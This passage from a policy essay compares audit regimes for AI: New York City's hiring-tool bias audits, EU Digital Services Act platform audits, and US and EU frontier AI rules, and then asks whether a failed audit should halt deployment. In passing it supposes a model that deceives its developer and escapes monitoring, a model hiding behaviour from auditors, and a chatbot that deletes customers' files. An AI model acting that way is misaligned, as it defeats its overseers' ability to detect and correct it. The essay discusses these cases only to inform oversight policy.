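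Employers without a posted audit were not necessarily breaking the law, so these numbers can't establish how common violations were. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough to be covered. It may also have sent its notices by email. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

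The findings also may not apply to warehouses or restaurants, because most of the employers in the sample had recently hired Cornell University graduates. Of the 391 employers, 124 were not advertising a New York job at the time. Excluding them makes little difference to the share with audits, since the students found 14 audits among the other 267, or about 5 per cent.

The posted results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, break the four-fifths rule. The two findings aren't quite comparable, because a tool breaks the rule if just one ratio is below 0.8, and the 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. But several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and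 one employer had removed a report that showed low ratios for two groups.

An employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Posting a ratio of 0.6 could give rejected applicants evidence for a much more expensive discrimination lawsuit. An employer that expects little enforcement may therefore find it cheaper to break the audit law than to obey it. If enough employers hide bad results, the published audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

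### The Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

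The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results. These violations were unproven, and some companies may have had several, but the difference still suggests that the department's check was superficial. The department had not used its own formal workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

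Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The department had therefore checked only employers that had made some effort to comply. It told the Comptroller that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it could not have found any without checking employers that had posted nothing.

The department blamed a lack of resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to train staff, track complaints and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It would not commit to looking for violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigating every violation the Comptroller had identified.

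The department has since become more ambitious. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, among other precautions. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. A larger department could check far more employers, but it is also targeting pricing and subscription practices, which affect many more New Yorkers than hiring tools do.

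In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) warns that the Trump administration is attacking the federal protection against disparate impact, which underlies the four-fifths rule. Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which used to enforce that protection. If employers fear lawsuits less, they may be more willing to publish bad results, but they will also have less reason to fix the problems behind them.

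### Did hiring change?

The clearest change in behaviour is that some employers stopped using AI hiring tools in New York City. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had dropped them for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools, even though nobody was enforcing the law.

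Nobody knows whether applicants benefited. If an employer drops a tool, the person who replaces it may be more biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure that. The city doesn't collect the audit reports in one place, so no one can track impact ratios over time. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to do good by making employers discuss whether they need the tools. That is plausible, but the only evidence is a few employers' own accounts.

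### How Europe audits large platforms

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. These include Facebook, TikTok, Amazon and Google Search. Article 37 requires each of them to commission and pay for an independent audit every year.

These audits cover platforms, including the recommendation algorithms that choose which posts or products a user sees. For example, the act requires platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user, and an auditor can check whether the option exists and works. The audits don't cover AI models as such, so no auditor has to test whether a language model can help with a cyberattack.

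In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). It had 159 million users in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOSE*). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra obligations, so it has not yet had to publish an audit (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). That audit will assess whether the service meets the act's requirements, which is much narrower than an audit of OpenAI or its models.

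The platform chooses its auditor, but Article 37 limits the choice. The auditor must have relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. It can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must agree not to do so for the following 12. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules deal with several of the threats to independence found in accounting, but they leave the platform free to replace an auditor whose report it dislikes, which was a central problem in the Gujarat factory audits.

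The auditor must reach a "reasonable" level of assurance, an accounting term for high but not absolute confidence. It judges each obligation separately and gives one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt an audit implementation report setting out what it will do. It can reject a recommendation but must explain why and describe any alternative measures.

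### Three rounds of results

In the first round of Digital Services Act audits, published in late 2024, 18 of the 19 platforms, all except Wikipedia, received negative reports, according to *From regulation to reality*, an article in Compact, a magazine published by the audit firm KPMG. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, also in Compact, reports that in the second round, a year later, 19 platforms received negative opinions, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one. The reports on Temu and another adult site had not appeared by then.

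These totals make the auditors look stricter than they were, because one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Suppose an audit covers 60 obligations and the platform has an independent 95 per cent chance of meeting each one. It then has only about a 5 per cent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of meeting them all. A negative opinion can therefore mean anything from one trivial failure to failure on almost every obligation.

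Auditors were much more lenient on the act's most important duties, to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as threats to public health or democratic debate. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 reports from the first round. Only X, formerly Twitter, received a negative opinion on these duties, and most other companies received positive opinions, with or without comments. The auditors largely checked whether a platform had written down a process for assessing risks, rather than whether the process identified the right risks or reduced them.

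For example, the act requires a platform to assess the risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this assessment. According to Albert, the auditors could instead have judged whether a particular launch needed an assessment, but they would then have had to decide what counts as a critical impact.

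Auditors gave four platforms no opinion on some of these duties. The European Contact Group, which represents large audit firms, had advised its members to withhold judgement on many matters that the Commission was already investigating. It said the Commission might have evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them. As a result, the public got no independent opinion on some of the matters that worried the regulator most. The Commission later fined one of the four platforms, AliExpress, €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

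### What X did with a bad audit

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the advice. It found that X had failed to examine how its recommendation algorithm, moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but never produced it. FTI also criticised X's policy of leaving some borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. X had counted the policy only as a way to reduce risk, although leaving the posts up could also create risk.

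X declined to follow the recommendations on these duties, saying that the rules were unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation.

Albert treats this as a sign that platforms can capture the audit system. X may have had other reasons for changing firms, and some audit laws require companies to rotate their auditors. But of the 19 platforms with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Whatever X intended, the change replaced a critical opinion with no opinion. Other platforms and their auditors will have noticed that this was possible.

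### Did the platforms change?

Snapchat is the only platform that moved from a negative opinion in the first round to a better one in the second. This is one case out of 18, but it could reflect real improvement, since a platform has to fix many small failures to escape a negative opinion.

There is even less evidence that audits have improved the platforms' risk reports. The civil liberties group Liberties compared the 2024 and 2025 reports and found no meaningful change in how they described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. These reports are not audits, but the auditors' recommendations should have improved them.

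The third round of reports is still coming out. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) finds that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, which few did the year before. Snapchat added the risks of children under 13 getting onto the platform and of criminals recruiting minors there, and Google added risks from people forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Scott and Jahangir caution that the reports don't show whether users are safer. The changes on child safety seem to owe more to the Commission's guidelines than to the auditors.

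Pornhub's case shows that repeated negative audit opinions can achieve little on their own. FTI found for the second year running that the site did not comply with its duty to protect minors. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across the site, arguing that it would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected this argument but can't compel Pornhub to act.

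By contrast, TikTok withdrew a programme that rewarded people for watching videos after the Commission opened a case over its launch without a prior risk assessment. This happened before the first audits came out. Platforms can clearly change a product quickly, but TikTok did so while a regulator was threatening it with penalties.

There was no comparison group for either the European or the New York law, so nobody can rule out some benefits from the audits, such as unreported repairs. But if the audits had substantially changed how platforms manage risk, the second round of reports should have shown more evidence of it.

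### Weak criteria, weak enforcement or weak auditors?

These explanations overlap, but a few comparisons help to separate them.

Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act show the effect of weak criteria, because auditors gave vague answers mainly where the law itself was vague. They gave firm answers on precise matters, such as whether a platform had kept the documents behind its risk assessment. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* found that in the second round auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation, where many duties are fairly specific. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found auditors reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks in any depth, especially those from recommendation algorithms.

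New York's criteria have different problems, and better auditors couldn't fix them. The impact ratio is precise, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer could fully comply even if its auditor correctly reported a ratio of 0.6. The law also defines covered tools so loosely that an employer can often decide it doesn't need an audit.

The 32 New York audits are the clearest example of weak enforcement. The department and the Comptroller reviewed the same reports under the same law, but the department found one problem and the Comptroller found 17. The European Commission has much greater powers and has used them, but it has based its fines on its own investigations. By December 2025, it had not said whether auditors may withhold opinions while it investigates.

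The audits of X provide the best evidence about auditors. The platform, its duties and the Commission's investigation stayed the same between the two rounds, but FTI gave negative opinions in the first and BDO gave no opinions in the second. The law's vagueness can't fully explain this, since FTI reached conclusions under the same wording. BDO was following its industry's published guidance, so it was probably more cautious than FTI, not less competent. In New York, the Comptroller's doubts about some auditors' independence and methods suggest that auditors were part of the problem there too. But the auditors who told researchers about unpublished reports had apparently done their work and found bias, which their clients then hid.

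The main weakness of New York's audit requirement is therefore the law itself, followed by its enforcement. Wright and colleagues recommend covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the score, and requiring employers to send their audits to a common repository. These changes would make it much easier to treat a missing audit as a violation. The researchers also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, though any particular number would be somewhat arbitrary.

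In Europe, the larger problem is that cautious auditors depend on the platforms they judge and have few benchmarks to support a harsh opinion. The Commission has begun to provide benchmarks in its guidelines on children. It could also require auditors to give an opinion during an investigation, based on the evidence they have, and require any platform that replaces a critical auditor to explain why.

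## What happens today when a developer fails or skips an audit?

New York City can fine an employer for skipping an audit, but not for using a hiring tool that scores badly in one. In Europe, a large platform that receives a negative opinion mainly has to explain how it will respond. Before deciding what should follow a "failed" audit, one therefore has to know what went wrong. A company can fall short in five ways:

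1. Refusing an audit. The chatbot company hires no auditor, or hires one and withholds the logs and interviews the auditor needs.
2. Missing a deadline. The hiring vendor gets its yearly audit in March, although the law required it in January.
3. Breaking a procedural rule. The audit took place, but the company never posted the summary, lost the records behind it, or chose an auditor who owned its shares.
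4. Being found unsafe. The auditor saw enough evidence and concluded that the system does unacceptable harm or could do so, for example because the chatbot can guide a novice through making a biological weapon.
5. Not fixing a known fault. An auditor reported a problem and the company had time to repair it, but the system is still running with the same problem.

These failures differ as evidence that a system is dangerous. A finding that the system is unsafe is direct evidence, and an unrepaired fault also shows that the company knew about it. A late audit is almost no evidence, since the auditor may have been short of staff. A refusal leaves outsiders with no way to find out whether the system is dangerous, but it doesn't show that it is.

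Procedural breaches vary the most in seriousness. A summary posted in the wrong place does no harm, but a chatbot company that skipped the cyberattack tests it had promised may have released a dangerous model without knowing it. Delay can also turn a missed deadline into a more serious failure, because a company that is a year late with an audit, rather than two weeks, has in effect refused it.

### Voluntary promises in the United States

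President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord asks for. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator should each check that the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

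The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will introduce technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the accord.

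This order is awkward because the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. The board committees may also review compliance before any auditor has finished, since no company has promised a completion date.

The scope of the audits is also open. Under the accord, the auditor is to assess whether the company's controls work, while the December statement describes hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could be a different job. One company could commission a review of its controls across every model, another could pay for two weeks of tests on its public chatbot, and both could say they had kept the promise. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, and the published commitments don't require a company to show them to anyone else.

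The accord carries no penalty either. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news outlet Semafor calling it "nonbinding". Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising industry self-regulation. A company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit might face an ordinary deception case, but one that openly admitted it had hired no auditor would face only embarrassment.

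If an audit finds a system unsafe or a fault goes unrepaired, the accord at least makes the board committee responsible for seeing that the problem is fixed. But the committee is part of the company, and outsiders may never learn what it decided. The accord also says that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

The administration has shown that it can delay a release without an audit. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 but began with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch. A White House request can therefore have a more immediate effect than a negative audit opinion, even though it needs no published criteria and gives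 the company no formal way to appeal. OpenAI agreed to this request, so it is unclear what would have happened if it had refused.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies mainly to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, including how it uses third parties to assess those risks and the measures against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

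The law doesn't require an independent audit. An earlier version of the bill would have made large developers hire an auditor every year from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement before the governor signed it. A developer that makes little use of outside evaluators can therefore comply by accurately disclosing that.

A company breaks the law if it fails to publish the required documents, fails to report a serious safety incident, makes a materially false statement about its risks, or doesn't follow its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If the chatbot company commits in its framework to an outside test before each major release, skipping one could cost it up to that amount. If it commits to nothing definite, skipping a test may not be a violation, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the commitments vague.

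Under SB 53, a finding that a model is unsafe has no legal consequence by itself. If an outside evaluator tells a developer that its chatbot could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer must still disclose its own assessment of the risk and follow its framework, which may commit it to holding the model back. But the act gives no official the power to order the developer to hold it back.

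New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned a developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended law is much closer to California's. It drops the ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. An early draft had also included a yearly independent audit, but this was removed before the June vote.

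The final act still differs from SB 53 in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee the law. But neither state makes it an offence to refuse an outside assessment.

Both laws also leave out gradual harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They count deaths, injuries and damage as a catastrophic risk only if these arise from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

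Illinois may go further than California and New York. Its legislature has passed a similar bill, SB 315, and IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies the bill's requirement for independent third-party audits as the main difference from those states' laws.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and for general-purpose models, such as those used in chatbots.

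A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a high-risk system and again after any substantial modification. The assessment checks the system against the act's requirements, such as those on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. If a notified body has to approve the system, that body can later suspend or withdraw the certificate. The hiring vendor assesses its own product, so it does not undergo an independent audit.

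The vendor also has time to prepare. Amendments to the act agreed this year moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Once the duties apply, national authorities will have strong powers. A withdrawal stops further supply of a system, while a recall takes it back from the organisations using it or disables it. The act separates several of the five failures:

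- If a system poses a risk and breaks the rules, the authority can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days at most. If the provider doesn't act, the authority can ban or restrict the system itself.
- If a system obeys every rule but is still dangerous, the authority can order the provider to remove the danger.
- If the fault is formal, such as a missing conformity mark, the authority must first give the provider a chance to correct it. It restricts or removes the system only if the fault persists.

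An unsafe system can therefore lead to a halt quite quickly, while a paperwork error leads to one only if the provider ignores it. Providers that break the high-risk rules also face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

The rules for general-purpose models started earlier, in August 2025. They require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm across the EU), report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The requirement to use an outside evaluator for these models comes from the EU's code of practice, not the act itself. Companies may sign the code as a way to show they comply with the act. Meta declined in 2025.

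Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation only if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and still found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is realistic given the shortage of auditors, but it would also benefit a company that hadn't searched very hard.

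Under the code, a signatory that judges a risk unacceptable should act, for example by withholding or withdrawing the model. The company makes this judgement itself. It must consider an outside evaluator's finding that the model is unsafe as evidence, but it is not bound by that finding.

The European Commission gained powers to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then order the developer to comply with the act or to reduce a serious risk. Where necessary, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer, again up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, simply for refusing to hand over documents or give access to the model, without first proving that the model is dangerous.

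The Commission does not appear to have ordered any general-purpose model off the market in the four months since then. But European authorities have halted AI products under other laws. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. The same authority issued an order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. Both orders were based on privacy law, and neither followed an independent audit.

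### Three bills in Congress

No federal law requires an audit of a frontier developer, but members of Congress have put forward three proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July with the Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that version as pending in a House committee. Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that she is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new version.

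The July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require two kinds of outside examination. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed organisation to assess whether that framework was good enough. The assessor would report at least every six months, and its work would include models used only inside the company.

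Under the bill, a developer that skips an audit could be fined up to $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so an audit 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. A year's delay could cost up to $365 million, which is more than a fifth of average yearly revenue for a company just above the $5 billion threshold. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, could also ask a court to order the company to comply.

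The July text forbids a large developer from developing, deploying or operating any frontier model without a current registration and a paid fee. Read literally, this rule would require a company that forgot to renew its registration to switch off its chatbot. But the specific penalty is only $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the maximum for skipping an audit.

Under the July text, an unsafe finding would mean that the company had not achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". To meet that standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Catastrophic risk is the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition is clear but hard to apply, because an assessor would have to weigh benefits such as faster medical research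 against harms such as a small chance of helping an attacker.

The assessor would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not hide an unsafe finding. The report would have to list any corrective actions the company needed to take. The bill also gives assessors a reason to report problems candidly, since they could lose their licence if models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The exception is when the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company then failed to make. However, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), assessors would have broad immunity from lawsuits over the harms they assess, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

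*Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the July version, points out that the bill would let the government see a great deal but act only on large events. For example, if a model deceived its developer and escaped monitoring, the developer would have to report this to officials within 72 hours even if nobody had been hurt, but officials would find it harder to justify stopping the model.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. They think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does by request. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent verification organisations to examine the models.

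This difference matters most when a developer refuses to cooperate. If a model needs approval before release, a developer that withholds evidence presumably could not release it. If the government has to intervene after release, the developer can keep offering the model until officials have grounds to block it, which may require the withheld evidence.

The SAFE AI Act relies least on private auditors. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also describes civil penalties for violations and a separate emergency power to stop models that pose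 "a serious and immediate danger".

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and it would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. They see timing as its biggest problem, because the emergency power would start almost immediately but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, officials could stop a model in an emergency but would have few of the routine tests that might warn them of one.

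SAFE has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and is the only one of the three current bills with support from both parties. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The table compares what each regime requires and what can happen if a company doesn't comply. Among the laws already passed, only the EU's expressly allows officials to take a model or system off the market for breaking AI rules.

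| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Main duty | Consequence of falling short | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Hire an external auditor by 31 December | None stated | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a safety framework; describe any use of outside assessors | Up to $1 million per violation | None in the act |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None in the act |
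| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Starts December 2027 for hiring tools | Conformity assessment, usually by the provider itself | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | National authorities can order withdrawal or recall |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Evaluate and reduce systemic risks; outside evaluation for those who signed the code | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
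| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Yearly audit; assessments every six months for the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day; court orders (July text) | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Obtain approval before release | No release without approval | Built into licensing |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposed | Pass government tests before internal use or release | Civil penalties; liability for some harm to others | The Commerce Secretary could block a release or order an emergency stop |

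## Should failing an audit halt deployment?

The sponsors of all three bills in Congress want the government to be able to block a dangerous model. A stricter idea is an automatic halt, under which a system that fails an independent audit stays off the market until its developer has fixed the fault. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, wants a mandatory review that keeps any failing model from the public. *The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits*, an essay posted on an online forum, would allow a release only after an independent auditor's positive finding. The argument runs roughly as follows:

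1. An audit without consequences does not change what a company does.
2. Some of the harm that AI systems can do is irreversible.
3. A developer earns money for as long as a faulty system stays in use, so it profits from putting off the repair.
4. Therefore, when a system fails an audit, its deployment should stop until the developer has fixed the fault.

These premises are not enough to justify halting deployment after a failed audit. They would justify a fine just as well, unless nothing milder than a halt would work. They also support a halt only if a system that fails an audit usually has a serious fault.

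### Would a milder penalty be enough?

Audits sometimes change behaviour without any penalty. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii reduced their error rates after *Gender Shades*, though they faced only bad publicity, but a small image classifier is cheap to improve. Europe's large platforms changed little after their negative audit opinions, and the Gujarat plants that cut pollution were overseen by a regulator that could shut off their utilities. Publicity probably works best when the problem is cheap to fix and the public can understand the audit's result, and often neither is true for a frontier model.

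METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frontier developers' commitments to halt deployment or development if a model gains dangerous abilities before the safeguards are ready. But companies can weaken or reinterpret these commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* calls on Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments", and finds it unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment without executives' agreement. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over when OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a model pursuing unintended goals. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous, two outside critics disagreed, and no independent body could settle the matter before release.

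"The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits" blames competition more than bad faith when developers fail to keep promises to stop. A developer that stops alone after finding a danger in its model loses ground to the others, so even a sincere promise may not last. That would explain why four leading American developers endorsed a possible pause in September, as Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*. They may be willing to stop if all of them have to.

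A fine could also bind every developer, but one whose model earned $5 million a day could pay the $1 million a day that the July text of the FRONTIER Act allows for one violation and still profit from leaving the model on sale. A halt costs the developer whatever the system would have earned, so the regulator doesn't have to guess the right amount. Unlike a fine, it also protects people while the developer repairs the system.

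Liability is the other main alternative. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harms would give developers' other duties consequences. This suits the hiring tool fairly well, because rejected applicants can sue and the vendor can usually pay them. Liability works badly for a catastrophe, because some victims may be dead and compensation is limited to what the company and its insurers can pay.

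A developer does not always profit from delaying repairs. If its chatbot deletes customers' files, those customers will leave, so the company has a strong reason to fix the problem quickly. The incentive to delay is strongest when the harm falls on people who are not customers, such as the victims of a criminal who used the chatbot.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

Some harm cannot be undone, such as deaths in a biological attack or the spread of a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them. This is a reason to halt deployment after a failed audit only if the fault could lead to such harm, and most audit failures do not involve that risk. If every negative opinion had led to a halt, the first round of Digital Services Act audits would have shut down almost all of Europe's largest platforms at once, some perhaps over small failures.

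A halt on public deployment may also come too late. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that recent high-profile incidents involved models their developers had not released. They propose audits in which researchers must explain, without AI's help, the work that AI did for them. If nobody responsible understands an important part of that work, the company would have to pause the release of every system that depends on it, including for internal testing. "The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits" also concedes that a model able to improve itself would already be dangerous during training. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot undo the release, so failing a later audit could not halt deployment.

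Halting deployment can also do irreversible harm. A hospital might lose a tool that catches dangerous drug combinations, or a security team might lose the model it uses to find flaws before attackers do. Sexton would address the second problem by releasing models in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. Tiered release helps with new models, but not with those people already rely on.

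### How often would a halt be a mistake?

An auditor can fail a sound system by misreading a test, using settings that no customer uses, or applying a rule too strictly. If serious faults are rare, even a small rate of such mistakes can mean that many of the systems that fail are sound.

Suppose auditors examine 1,000 systems, 50 of which have a serious fault. The audits catch 80 per cent of the faulty systems, or 40, and wrongly fail 10 per cent of the 950 sound ones, or 95. If every failure halted deployment, 95 of the 135 halts, or about 70 per cent, would stop a sound system.

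That alone doesn't make halting wrong, because a mistaken halt may cost much less than a mistaken release. A halt is worth its cost if:

chance of a serious fault × harm the halt would prevent > cost of the halt

The harm here is the average amount a halt would prevent if the fault were real, not the worst imaginable case. The cost includes losses to both customers and the developer. With a 30 per cent chance of a fault, the harm must be more than about 3.4 times the cost to justify a halt (1 ÷ 0.296).

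| Situation | Faulty systems that fail | Sound systems that fail | Chance that a failing system is faulty | Harm must exceed the cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% have a serious fault, one audit | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% | 3.4 |
| 1% have a serious fault, one audit | 8 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 7.5% | 13 |
| 5% have a serious fault, two failed audits | 32 of 50 | 9.5 of 950 | 77% | 1.3 |
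| 1% have a serious fault, two failed audits | 6.4 of 10 | 9.9 of 990 | 39% | 2.5 |

The audit is useful even when most failures are false alarms. Without an audit, halting a system picked at random from the 5 per cent group would be justified only if the harm were at least 20 times the cost of halting it.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching extra faults. If the audits wrongly failed only 2 per cent of sound systems, the factor would fall from 3.4 to about 1.5. Raising the share of faults they catch from 80 to 95 per cent would lower it only to 3. A scheme that halts systems should therefore put much of its effort into confirming failures.

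Nobody appears to have measured either error rate for real audits of frontier models, and the assumed 80 per cent catch rate may be too high. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the automated investigator found the hidden behaviour about 22 per cent of the time. At that catch rate, with the same false-alarm rate, a system that failed its audit would have only about a 10 per cent chance of having a serious fault. The harm from such a fault would then have to be almost ten times the cost of halting deployment to justify a halt.

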